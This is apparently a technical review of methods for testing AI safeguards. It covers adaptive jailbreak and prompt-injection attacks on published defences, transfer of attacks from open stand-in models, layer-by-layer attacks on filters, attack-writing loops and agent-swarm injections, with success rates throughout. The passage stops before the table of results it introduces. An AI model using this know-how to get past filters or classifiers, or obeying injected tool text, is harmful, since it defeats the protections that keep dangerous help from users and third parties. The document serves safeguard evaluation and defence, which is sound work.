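They tried these on 12 published defences and chose, for each one, the attack they thought most likely to succeed.

| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
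| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on prompt injections | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate classifier | Search | Above 90% each |
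| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate classifier | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Repeats the run with a different request | Search | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues saw rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching when they used a benchmark's own static attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% on the same benchmark.

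The human attackers beat every defence they faced, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected set of scenarios, the people collectively succeeded every time, while the search attack succeeded 69% of the time. Hundreds of people trying different ideas have an advantage over one program, but a system open to the public faces hundreds of people too.

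This is very strong evidence that a near-zero score on a static test is a poor guide to robustness. It is weaker evidence about how commercial products would fare. Most of the 12 were research defences, and the researchers tested each one in isolation, without account bans or staff watching for suspicious activity. The search attack on the filters also had access to each filter's confidence score, which a company would normally hide from users. The percentages come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

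Even a strong adaptive test can't prove that a defence is secure. A failed attack is stronger evidence of security the harder the testers tried. Nasr and colleagues recommend that people who propose a defence spend some time attacking it by hand, since they know it best.

### What a static test can still establish

A static test can show that a defence is bad. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) assumes an attacker who uses publicly available attacks and doesn't know which defence is in place. If a defence fails under these conditions, its developer can't attribute the failure to an unrealistically strong attacker.

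The nonprofit FAR.AI did this on a large scale for deployed models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that an attacker can combine in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area.

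To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per area and dropped it from any area where it succeeded on fewer than four. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests and then on the full set. A jailbroken open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote many of the requests, and three other open models rated some of them because closed models often refused to.

| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
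|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one area, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert had not tailored them to any model. An attacker who knows which techniques tend to work is much more dangerous than one who guesses, so a claim about a safeguard should state the attacker's skill separately from their computing power.

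The random search cost about $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, assuming the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The $58 figure is for a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area, and the random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. FAR.AI's own announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore overstates the result when it describes the $58 attack as working in every area tested.

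The results count against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they are only weak evidence that the other two models are well protected. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which are the most likely to work against a strong safeguard, because they cost too much to run across the whole test. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one adaptive method evaded the classifiers on three older Claude models at least 92% of the time. Claude Fable 5 may be better protected, but a test without adaptive attacks can't show whether it is. FAR.AI accepts this and describes its leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

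### How large a budget to grant the attacker

Nasr and colleagues give their attacker a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. They accept that some systems, such as modern ciphers, are secure only because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has. But they don't think a defence is secure in this sense if a cluster of GPUs can beat it in a day.

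Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, take a different view. They argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, and shouldn't aim for perfect robustness. Classical security has a name for this expense, the work factor, which is the computing effort needed to break a system. To measure it, they count the arithmetic operations in each step of an attack. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) takes about

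operations ≈ 2 × N × L

They add up the operations for the target, the judge and any model that writes the attacks. Then they plot how the share of harmful requests that have succeeded changes with the average operations spent per request, and note where the curve reaches 50%.

Their results show that two models with similar attack success rates can require very different amounts of computation to attack. Ready-made templates succeeded within ten tries on 99% of requests to the smallest model in the open Qwen2.5 family and 94% of requests to one 14 times its size. But reaching a 50% success rate took 8.2 trillion operations on the smaller model and 22.8 trillion on the larger one. With a gradient attack, it took 20 trillion and about 400 trillion.

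Still, none of these attacks takes enough effort to deter anybody. The gradient attack, the most demanding method in the study, took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics chip for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. The targets were small open models without filters. On a commercial product, the attacker would also have to pay for live queries and avoid being noticed, and these obstacles probably account for most of a good defence's work factor.

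The disagreement is partly about what a test should measure. A test with a very large budget checks whether the defence has a weakness that somebody will eventually find. That is the right test if the attackers include well-funded groups, or if one successful attack would soon spread to everyone. A test with a limited budget checks whether a certain kind of person would fail or give up before finding one.

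Many developers mainly need to know whether their safeguards stop a particular kind of person. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that developers' published biosafety thresholds typically concern help for people with "limited scientific expertise". A classifier meant to stop such people may still work as intended even if a team of specialists with a lot of computing power can beat it.

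But the limited budget should include whatever the novice can buy or borrow. If a data-centre chip rents for $3 an hour, the $30,000 limit used by Clymer and colleagues would pay for a hundred chips for about four days, which is more than the one day on a cluster that Nasr and colleagues dismiss as too easy. So the main difference between the novice and the specialist is knowledge rather than money, and the novice can get some of that knowledge from an open model or from an expert who posts a working jailbreak.

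Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this. Their red team looks for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, and their hypothetical developer buys jailbreaks once their price falls to what a novice might pay. An evaluator who assumes a novice attacker should also let the red team use the best open models. Otherwise the test will overstate how well the safeguard works against novices who have those models.

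The evaluator can serve both purposes by running the strongest attack they can and recording the resources it had used by each success. Clymer and colleagues similarly plot, for each red-teamer, the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the time spent. A developer worried about novices can read the early part of the curve, while one worried about governments should look at all of it. Turning the curve into an estimate of harm is harder, because the estimate depends partly on experts' guesses about how long novices would keep trying.

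### Deciding what counts as a success

Because the success rate rises with the number of tries, the tester should collect several answers for each attack, up to the live query budget stated in the claim.

In large tests, another language model judges most of these answers. Timm and colleagues used automated scores for how fully the answer complied, how relevant it was, and how much of a checklist of harmful details it contained. An answer had to pass on all three. When they compared the verdicts with human labels on 600 answers, the automated judge had flagged 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

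With a judge error rate of 2.3% per answer, the chance of a false success on each question grows with repeated sampling. If a tester collects ten answers per question and counts any flagged answer as a success, the tester will record a false success on about 21% of the questions where the attack failed (1 − 0.977¹⁰), assuming independent errors. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can also exploit a judge's weaknesses, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

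The missed successes matter more for FAR.AI's results. With a miss rate of 23.6%, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely passing the 75% threshold. In biology the judge missed 33% of the successes, so the same jailbreak would score about 67% and fail. The best jailbreaks probably get fuller answers that the judge is less likely to miss, and ten expert combinations passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Even so, the lack of universal biology jailbreaks in the random search is weak evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are safer in biology than in other areas.

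The judge should also check whether the answer is useful, because a jailbreak can make the answer worse, particularly if it makes the model work in a strange code or play an elaborate role. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the answer from the same model without safeguards. Timm and colleagues required specific, relevant instructions but didn't check whether they were correct.

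Jailbreaking a model can reduce its ability, a loss researchers call the "jailbreak tax". This loss may protect defenders less than they once had some reason to hope, because more capable models seem to cope better with the distraction of a jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. The researchers therefore advise developers not to count on a loss of ability when they argue that a model is safe.

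That advice seems right, though multiple-choice questions may underestimate the loss in real projects. The loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary trial on a longer autonomous task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average. An evaluator should therefore measure the loss on tasks like the ones in the claim.

Finally, the test needs harmless requests, because a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. The demonstration system that refused 99.92% of one set of harmless chemistry questions came close to blocking everything. Stricter filtering tends to stop more attacks but also more honest users. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful prompt injections looked so ordinary that a filter could hardly catch them without also blocking a lot of normal text.

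GovAI therefore wants developers to report how often their safeguards block harmless biology requests, alongside how easily attackers get past them. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has built a benchmark that covers both, described in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. In any test, both numbers should come from the same version of the product with the same filter settings. Otherwise a developer could report attack results from a strict setting and the refusal rate from a lenient setting used in the product it sells.

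## Testing attacks prepared on open stand-in models

A precise claim about a safeguard includes a limit on the attacker's offline computing, and the evaluator has to use that computing as a real attacker would. One way is to try attacks on an open stand-in model and send only the most promising ones to the real product. The danger depends on how well the attacks work on the stand-in and how much of that success transfers to the product.

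### Searching for text that gets an answer

Andy Zou and colleagues published the best-known search method for language models in 2023, under the name Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The attacker adds a short string of text to a request and keeps changing the string until the model is likely to open its answer the way the attacker wants. Suppose the attacker wants a limerick about football from a food-only model. If the answer opens with "Sure, here is a limerick", it will probably go on with one, because a language model produces each word to fit the words before it. The attacker therefore looks for added text that lowers

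loss = −log p(desired opening | request + added text)

where p is the probability that the model produces that opening. If the opening has a chance of one in a thousand, the loss is 6.9 (using natural logarithms). If the added text raises the chance to one in two, the loss falls to 0.7.

Nobody can try every possible string. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens. GCG narrows the search by looking inside the model, where each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss would respond to a small change in those numbers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, write the estimated loss after replacing one token with another as

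L(new) ≈ L(old) + ∇L · (e_new − e_old)

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the two tokens and ∇L is the gradient at the old one. The estimate is cheap but rough, so GCG uses it only to draw up a shortlist. At each step it takes several hundred single-token replacements from the shortlist, runs the model on each, and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss.

Zou and colleagues usually ran 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 evaluations of the model. A company that received 256,000 nearly identical requests would probably notice, and many products don't show users the probabilities that the search needs. An attacker who runs the search on a private copy of an open model avoids both problems.

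Xu and colleagues found that models often produce the target opening and then refuse anyway, or write something that looks harmful but isn't, such as a program that names a dangerous function but implements it safely. They changed the loss, first to penalise refusals after the opening and then to penalise useless continuations. They also changed how the search ranks replacements, because GCG can rank a large step highly even when its direction is slightly wrong. Their version succeeded on every test request for three open models, while GCG succeeded on 54% for the hardest of them, Llama 2 7B. An evaluator who uses only the original GCG will therefore underestimate what a current attacker can do on the stand-in.

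Random search can find attack strings about as well as a search guided by gradients. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) replaced tokens at random and kept whichever string gave the lowest loss. With about 250,000 evaluations for each method, the simplest version of their search succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 2 7B and the gradient-based GCG on 45%, a difference within the margin of error. The success rate rose to about 80% when they saved a varied set of strings during the search, checked the full answers these produced, and attacked with the strings that worked.

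*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports a similar comparison for prompt injection. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, random replacements succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient-guided ones about 25%. An open model therefore mostly gives an attacker unlimited private tries, with an exact score for each. AI agents have also improved the search algorithms by experimenting on open models, according to *Claudini* (2026).

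### What predicts transfer

A string that works perfectly on the stand-in may fail on the target. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, found that jailbreaks often overfit, meaning they come to depend on details of how one particular model produces text. Nurlanov and colleagues saw signs of this when they varied the length of the added text. Strings of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the stand-in, but strings of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better. The string that scores highest on the stand-in may therefore not be the best one to use against the target.

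Angell and colleagues looked for a way to predict transfer. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to each of 313 harmful requests and tried the resulting 10,329 inputs on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Using each model as a stand-in for every other model gives 20 × 19 = 380 pairs of stand-in and target.

One of the two predictors is the jailbreak's strength on the stand-in, measured as the average score of ten sampled answers. Another model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful). A jailbreak that gets a perfect harmful answer five times and a refusal five times has a strength of 0.5, but someone who samples only one answer can't distinguish it from a jailbreak that always works or one that never does. For nearly one input in five, the best and worst of the ten answers were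 at opposite ends of the scale.

The other predictor is how similar the two models are on the inside. Angell and colleagues gave both models the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded each model's internal state about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every instruction, they listed the 100 others whose internal states were closest to it. A question about boiling eggs might have questions about poaching fish among its neighbours. They then compared the two models' lists:

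similarity = links in both models' lists / links in either model's list

If two models agree on 50 of each instruction's 100 neighbours, 50 of every 150 links are shared, so the similarity is 0.33. Refusals don't affect the measure much, because all the instructions are harmless.

For each pair of models, the researchers measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted whether it would work on the other. They counted a jailbreak as working if the best of ten answers scored at least 0.5. They then calculated the probability that a jailbreak that worked on the target had been stronger on the stand-in than one that failed. A probability of 0.5 is no better than chance. They did this with each model as the target in turn and averaged the two results.

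An attack's strength never predicted its success poorly between highly similar models. Between less similar models, prediction varied, but strength still predicted success well in some pairs. It predicted success more closely when both models had at least 14 billion parameters. A developer therefore can't assume its model is safe just because no open model closely resembles it.

These results measure how well stand-in models rank jailbreaks, not how often the jailbreaks work on the target. Prediction can be perfect even if only 1% of jailbreaks work on the target, as long as those are the strongest ones on the stand-in. Some of the prediction may also come from jailbreaks that are good or bad on every model. But the ranking is still useful to an attacker who can make only a few live attempts, because they can use it to choose which attacks to send.

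Outsiders can't calculate how similar an open model is to a closed one, because they can't see the closed model's internal states. They have to guess from clues such as its model family. The closed model's developer can calculate the similarity for any open model it downloads, and so can find out which stand-ins are most worrying before any attacker does.

### Training a stand-in to resemble the target

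An attacker without a good stand-in can try to make one by training an open model on the target's harmless answers. The aim here is a practice model that fails in the same ways as the target, not one with new abilities. Angell and colleagues tried this on three pairs of models from different families:

| Target | Stand-in |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B |

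The training data for each stand-in combined the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions with 5,120 examples of the stand-in's own refusals. Without the refusal examples, training might make the stand-in stop refusing requests, and a stand-in that refuses nothing is useless for practising jailbreaks.

In the Gemma pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to sharing about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. These are large changes, since few untrained pairs scored above 0.5. Training one Llama model on the answers of another barely changed their similarity, probably because they were already so similar.

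Transfer improved in all three pairs. The researchers tested it with the fixed collection of jailbreaks and with new ones built by gradient search on each stand-in. Because the jailbreaks in the fixed collection stayed the same, the training only made the stand-in a better guide to which of them would work on the target. With gradient search, the training also helped produce better jailbreaks.

Angell and colleagues think that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how a model represents a request internally. To predict the target's answers to thousands of ordinary questions, such as ones about recipes and homework, the stand-in has to represent those questions in a similar way, and it seems to pick up some of the same flaws. A text that makes one model treat a forbidden request as acceptable is then more likely to work on the other.

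The results fit that explanation but don't prove it. Transfer didn't closely follow the rise in similarity during training, possibly because the researchers measured similarity at only one layer. The gradient search may also have improved for a simpler reason. It aims for an opening written by the stand-in, and a stand-in trained on the target's answers writes more like the target, so the target may be more likely to produce those openings.

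The researchers could collect as many answers as they liked because all the targets were open models. An attacker of a real product would have to use ordinary accounts, and 52,000 requests is a lot to send that way. Fewer might be enough, since similarity rose quickly early in training and then levelled off, but the experiments don't show how many are needed.

This training also copies only the model. A product's separate filters let harmless questions through, so the answers contain little information about what those filters block. Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers for this reason.

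### A test with filters in front and behind

Attackers can build stand-ins for filters too. In *STACK*, a study led by FAR.AI, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a three-layer defence around the model Qwen3-14B. One classifier reads the request, the model itself can refuse, and another classifier reads the answer before the user sees it. In the strongest version, both classifiers were copies of the open model Gemma 2 9B, given written instructions and a few examples of what to block.

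The researchers first tried known attacks. The most effective one rewrites the request using persuasion techniques, and the researchers allowed 40 tries per request. Against the strongest defence, it failed on every request in a set about severe harms such as chemical weapons.

They then attacked the layers one at a time. They used the same persuasive rewriting against the model, and searched for one text that made the first classifier accept any request and another that made the second classifier accept any answer. The second text had to appear in the answer, so the attack also got the model to repeat it. Attacking each layer separately required knowing which layer had blocked each failed attempt. According to McKenzie and colleagues, Anthropic's interface for Claude Opus 4 showed this directly, and users of GPT-5 could infer it from indirect signs.

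In another version, the researchers prepared the two texts on stand-in classifiers to which they had full access, including exact scores. They built these classifiers from Qwen3 with much simpler instructions than the target's, so that the stand-ins differed from the target in both model and wording.

| Attack | Feedback from the target's defences | Success | Computing for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
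| Persuasive rewriting alone | None used | 0% | No search |
| Layer by layer on the target | Which layer blocked each attempt | 71% | 507 GPU-hours |
| Texts prepared on the stand-in | Which finished texts beat each classifier | 33% | 15 GPU-hours |

The 33% result shows that attacks on filters can transfer, but it overstates what someone could do with a stand-in alone, because the researchers picked the best texts by testing them on the target's own classifiers, one at a time. They did this to save time, and they argue that an attacker could test pairs of texts on the whole product instead. That would probably work, but it would take extra live tries. Someone who had to choose a single pair without testing any would presumably do worse than 33%.

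The 71% also slightly overstates the attacker's success, because it comes from the best of four finished attacks. The search that produced it sent the target a huge number of requests. For the first classifier alone, the researchers made 20 separate runs of 1,024 rounds each, and a company should notice traffic like that. An attacker who prepares the texts on a stand-in needs to send the target only the 40 rewritten versions of each request after choosing the texts.

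The test favored the defender in one way, because McKenzie and colleagues set the classifiers strictly enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high. A business would lose a lot of customers at that rate, and looser filters would presumably be easier to beat. On the other hand, the model (14 billion parameters) and the filters (9 billion) were small, and a large company can train better ones. The researchers say they also found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking one component at a time, so the approach isn't limited to small models, but the 71% and 33% figures apply only to the small system.

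A developer can make both attacks harder. If every refusal looks the same and takes the same time, the attacker can't tell which layer to work on. A filter that checks the answer while the model is still writing it should completely stop the attack that uses a stand-in model, because the transferred text only worked at the end of an answer, and by then the filter would already have checked the harmful part.

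It also helps to make filters hard for attackers to imitate, for instance by training them on private data. Attackers can use openly released safety classifiers as stand-ins, so McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to publish classifiers closely related to the ones they use.

### Whether attacks still reach newer models

The usual objection is that attacks transfer unreliably from open models to closed ones, and that the impressive numbers come from old targets. Nurlanov and colleagues, for example, developed attacks on several open models at once and sent up to 20 finished strings per request to closed models. They succeeded on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% to Gemini Pro 1.5 and 22.0% to GPT-4 Turbo. The two OpenAI models date from November 2023 and the stand-ins were old too, so the study doesn't directly test how well attacks developed on today's open models work against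 today's products.

Hofer and colleagues tested newer targets in June 2026. Their attacks are prompt injections against AI agents that can use tools, in four simulated settings: office work, banking, travel and team chat. When a hidden instruction tells the agent to send an email, the attack counts as successful only if the agent sends it. This is harder than getting a chatbot to write forbidden text, because the agent has to call the right tool with the right details.

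The researchers used GCG on Qwen3-4B to find 15 tokens to put before the instruction and 15 to put after it. Some injections were for one task, and others were meant to work across many. The researchers then sent the injections, unchanged, to seven other models. They used only injections that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, so a failure on another model meant that the injection had not transferred.

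| Target | Injections for one task | Injections for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the stand-in itself) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% each | Below 2% each |

Attacks prepared on a tiny Qwen model still worked fairly often on a Qwen model almost 60 times its size, but they nearly always failed on models outside the family. This fits Angell and colleagues' finding that similar models share weaknesses. It suggests that a large target isn't safe just because the stand-in is small. Hofer and colleagues also cite a large public competition in which 95 attacks that worked on Qwen failed on every closed model.

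The objection is largely right about simple transfer. Someone who runs GCG on one small open model and sends the results to a leading closed model will probably get nowhere. But the drop since Nurlanov and colleagues' results can't all be due to better targets, because Hofer and colleagues used a single stand-in with 4 billion parameters, set a harder task, and reported the success rate per try instead of the best of 20. They say that developing attacks on several models at once might improve transfer, and they leave open whether the barrier will last as open models approach the ability of closed ones.

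Their tests also didn't include a stand-in trained on the target's answers. None of these studies combined the best available techniques, which would mean developing short attacks on several large, current open models, training those models on the target's answers, and aiming the attacks at a current closed product with its filters on. Until a study does this, the low numbers are good evidence only about weak attackers.

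### Choosing the stand-ins

If a developer builds its product on an open model, an attacker can practise on the same model, and the evaluator should do so too. For other products, the evaluator should begin with the open models most closely related to the target. Google and OpenAI publish open models alongside their closed ones. None of these studies measured how closely Gemma resembles Gemini or gpt-oss resembles GPT-5, but the two companies could easily check, and Hofer and colleagues' results for Qwen are a good reason to do so.

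Once the stand-ins include the target's relatives, their variety matters more than their number. When Nurlanov and colleagues added stand-ins that split text into tokens differently, success on GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.2% to 22.0%. Both figures are fractions of 41, so the rise is probably from five requests to nine, which is a small difference to rely on. The result makes sense, though, because a string that has to work on several unlike models can't depend on the quirks of one. Three models from different families are therefore probably more useful than three sizes of Llama. An evaluator can keep adding families until the success rate on the target stops rising.

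The evaluator also needs stand-ins for the product's filters, because even a good imitation of the model doesn't show how the classifiers around it behave. The evaluator can build them from open models and a published description of what the filters block, as McKenzie and colleagues did.

The developer should also measure how similar each stand-in is to its own model and report it with the results. Suppose the closest stand-in scores 0.25 and its attacks all fail. An attacker might soon have a much better one, since Angell and colleagues raised the similarity of a pair of models from 0.28 to 0.42 in less than one pass through the training data. The evaluator should try the same training, with as many answers as an attacker could realistically collect. If the claim allows 5,000 live requests, the evaluator should train on no more than that and subtract the requests used for training from those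 left for the attack.

Sending the target a varied set of attacks is also better than sending only the one that worked best on the stand-in, which may be overfitted to that model. McKenzie and colleagues found that their four finished attacks differed a lot in how well they worked, even though each part had done well separately.

### Why failed transfer proves little

A failed transfer can make a model look safer than it is. In Hofer and colleagues' main test of GPT-5, which used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, injections transferred from open models succeeded less than 1% of the time. The researchers then used a language model to write injections and revise them based on GPT-5's responses. These injections succeeded in only 4.7% of tries, but at least one of four separately developed attacks succeeded in 30% of the combinations.

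An attack may fail to transfer because the safeguard is strong, the search was too short, the stand-in was too different from the product, or the attack was weak to begin with. The evaluator can distinguish some of these causes by keeping one open model out of the search and then testing the attacks on it. If the attacks don't transfer to that model either, their failure on the product is very little evidence that the safeguard is strong.

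The developer can also run the same search directly on its own model. If this search finds attacks that work while the transferred attacks fail, the product has the weakness, but attackers haven't found a stand-in good enough to reveal it. The developer is then relying on its weights staying secret, though it can't easily replace them if they leak, and on other companies not releasing a similar open model.

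Even if every attack in a well-run test fails, later attacks may succeed. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), or 5% after 60 failures. This estimate assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones, whereas a real attacker would look for different ones.

The developer should therefore keep its conclusion narrow. For example, it could say that attacks prepared on three named open models, with 500 GPU-hours and 200 live tries, didn't succeed in October 2026. That result rules out success by an attacker who uses the same models and methods within those limits. It doesn't rule out success by an attacker who uses an open model released later, or who uses an open model to write a new attack in response to each of the product's refusals.

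## Testing with open models that write the attacks

An attack prepared on a stand-in model fails if the real product doesn't share the stand-in's weakness. An attacker can avoid this problem by having an open model write attacks for the product itself and revise them after every refusal. The open model doesn't have to be similar to the product's model, because the product's replies guide the revisions. The drawback is that the attacker must send every attempt to the live product.

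### How the loop works

The attack writer starts with a goal and instructions, which usually include examples of tactics. After each try, it uses the target's reply and the judge's score to revise the attack.

In the cookery example, the assistant may discuss only food. The writer asks for a limerick about football, the assistant refuses, and the judge gives 1 out of 10. The writer then asks for a limerick about a half-time pie. The assistant's limerick mentions a goalkeeper in the last line, so the judge gives 5. Next, the writer asks for a version that keeps the pie but says more about the goalkeeper.

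Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, compared four ways of using an attack writer, with about 25 tries per harmful request:

- PAIR runs five separate attempts of five rounds each.
- TAP writes several variants in each round, keeps the best two and branches out from those.
- Crescendo begins a conversation innocently and moves towards the forbidden request, taking back any message that the target refuses.
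- PAP draws on a list of 40 tactics and doesn't revise its attacks.

TAP did best overall, but Crescendo and PAP did better against some of the best-guarded targets, so an evaluator should run more than one method.

Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with the same two attack writers and different judges. Better judges were better at picking the most promising attack, but the share of requests on which at least one of the 25 tries worked hardly changed. An evaluator can therefore use a cheap judge inside the loop and check all the answers with a better one afterwards.

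A judge can also explain why an attack failed. In *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), the judge might explain that a prompt injection failed because the target detected that the text looked out of place, and the writer then works out what to change. The open model Qwen3.6-35B was both judge and writer. Other systems change the writer itself. For example, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) ranks attacks by how well they worked and trains the writer on the ranking.

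### Why open models suit the job

An open model with its refusals removed will write attacks that a closed model might refuse, and no company supervises its use. The target system's developer sees only the attacks sent to the system, not the instructions given to the open model, the discarded drafts or the notes on what worked.

Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from 22 open models, which changed their scores on a general knowledge test by at most four percentage points. It also led some models to answer the harmful question themselves instead of writing an attack. The researchers reduced this problem by also training the models on about a thousand ordinary instructions.

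An evaluator should therefore read some of the attack-writing model's output. If that model refuses or misinterprets the task, the target will look safe without having been properly tested. *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* (2025) counts the attack-writing model's refusals separately from the target's.

### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of models, in which one model wrote attacks against the other. The attack writers were open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the 29 targets included closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. For each pair, they used 50 harmful requests and recorded the highest success rate that any attack method reached.

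They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to law. Attack writers with higher scores succeeded more often, almost in a straight line. Targets with higher scores were harder to break, and success fell quickly once the target scored higher than the best writer. The researchers therefore compared the two scores:

gap = logit(writer's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

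The logit stretches the ends of the scale. Going from 90% to 95% halves a model's errors, and it counts for nearly four times as much as going from 50% to 55%. For each target, the researchers then fitted a line:

logit(attack success rate) = k × gap + b

Here k sets how strongly the success rate depends on the gap, and b sets the success rate when writer and target are equally able. That rate is 50% if b is zero, and a well-guarded target has a low b.

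For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fit gave k = 1.18 and b = 0.30. Suppose the model scores 85% on MMLU-Pro, a logit of 1.735. The open model Qwen2.5 72B scored 62%, a logit of 0.490, so the gap is 0.490 − 1.735 = −1.245. The fitted line gives a logit of 1.18 × (−1.245) + 0.30 = −1.169, which converts to a success rate of 24%.

| Attack writer | Writer's score | Gap | Predicted success on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
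| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | −1.895 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62% | −1.245 | 24% |
| An imaginary open model as able as the target | 85% | 0 | 57% |

Replacing the small Qwen with the large one nearly doubles the predicted success rate against the same target. A developer who tested the safeguard once and left it alone would become less safe each time someone released a better open model.

The exact percentages are much less reliable. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap explains less than half of the variation in success, and the last row extrapolates well beyond the data, because no writer in the study scored above 62%. The researchers tested the open models without step-by-step reasoning but took the closed models' scores from published results, which probably allowed it. Putting a new open model's published score into the formula may therefore overestimate its ability as an attacker.

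The single line that Panfilov and colleagues give for all targets together (k = 1.73, b = −0.79) also doesn't agree with the separate fits it should summarise, all but one of which have a higher b. In the example above, it predicts a success rate of only 5% for Qwen2.5 72B. The paper uses this line to forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. The general idea is plausible, but the forecast's numbers aren't reliable.

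Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their ability scores would suggest. In the fit for Llama 2 7B, an equally able attack writer would succeed only about 2% of the time. Heavy safety training can evidently protect a model against much more capable attackers, though the Llama 2 models were also known for refusing harmless requests.

### Google DeepMind's swarm of attack writers

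The models in that study are now old. In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test with current models. Their paper, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, studied prompt injection against AI agents that can use tools.

They built 100 scenarios. In one, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session. The booking tool's reply contains the attacker's text, which is meant to make the agent record certain blood pressure and heart rate readings in an unrelated health app. An attack succeeds only if the agent calls the right tool with almost exactly the right details. A partly correct call earns a partial score, which gives the attack writers a signal when they are getting closer.

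For each scenario, eight teams of two agents search for an injection that works. Each agent gets up to 20 tries, for a maximum of 320 per scenario. The agents see a leaderboard of the best attempts and share notes on a whiteboard. Each team starts with a strategy, usually from a collection that the researchers had built by attacking an older Gemini model.

The researchers report attack resistance, the opposite of the attack success rate:

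resistance at k tries = scenarios in which the first k tries all fail / all scenarios

The table shows the results with Gemini models as the attack writers. Every column except the last gives resistance at 150 tries. A resistance of 87% means that the attack writers broke 13% of the scenarios within 150 tries.

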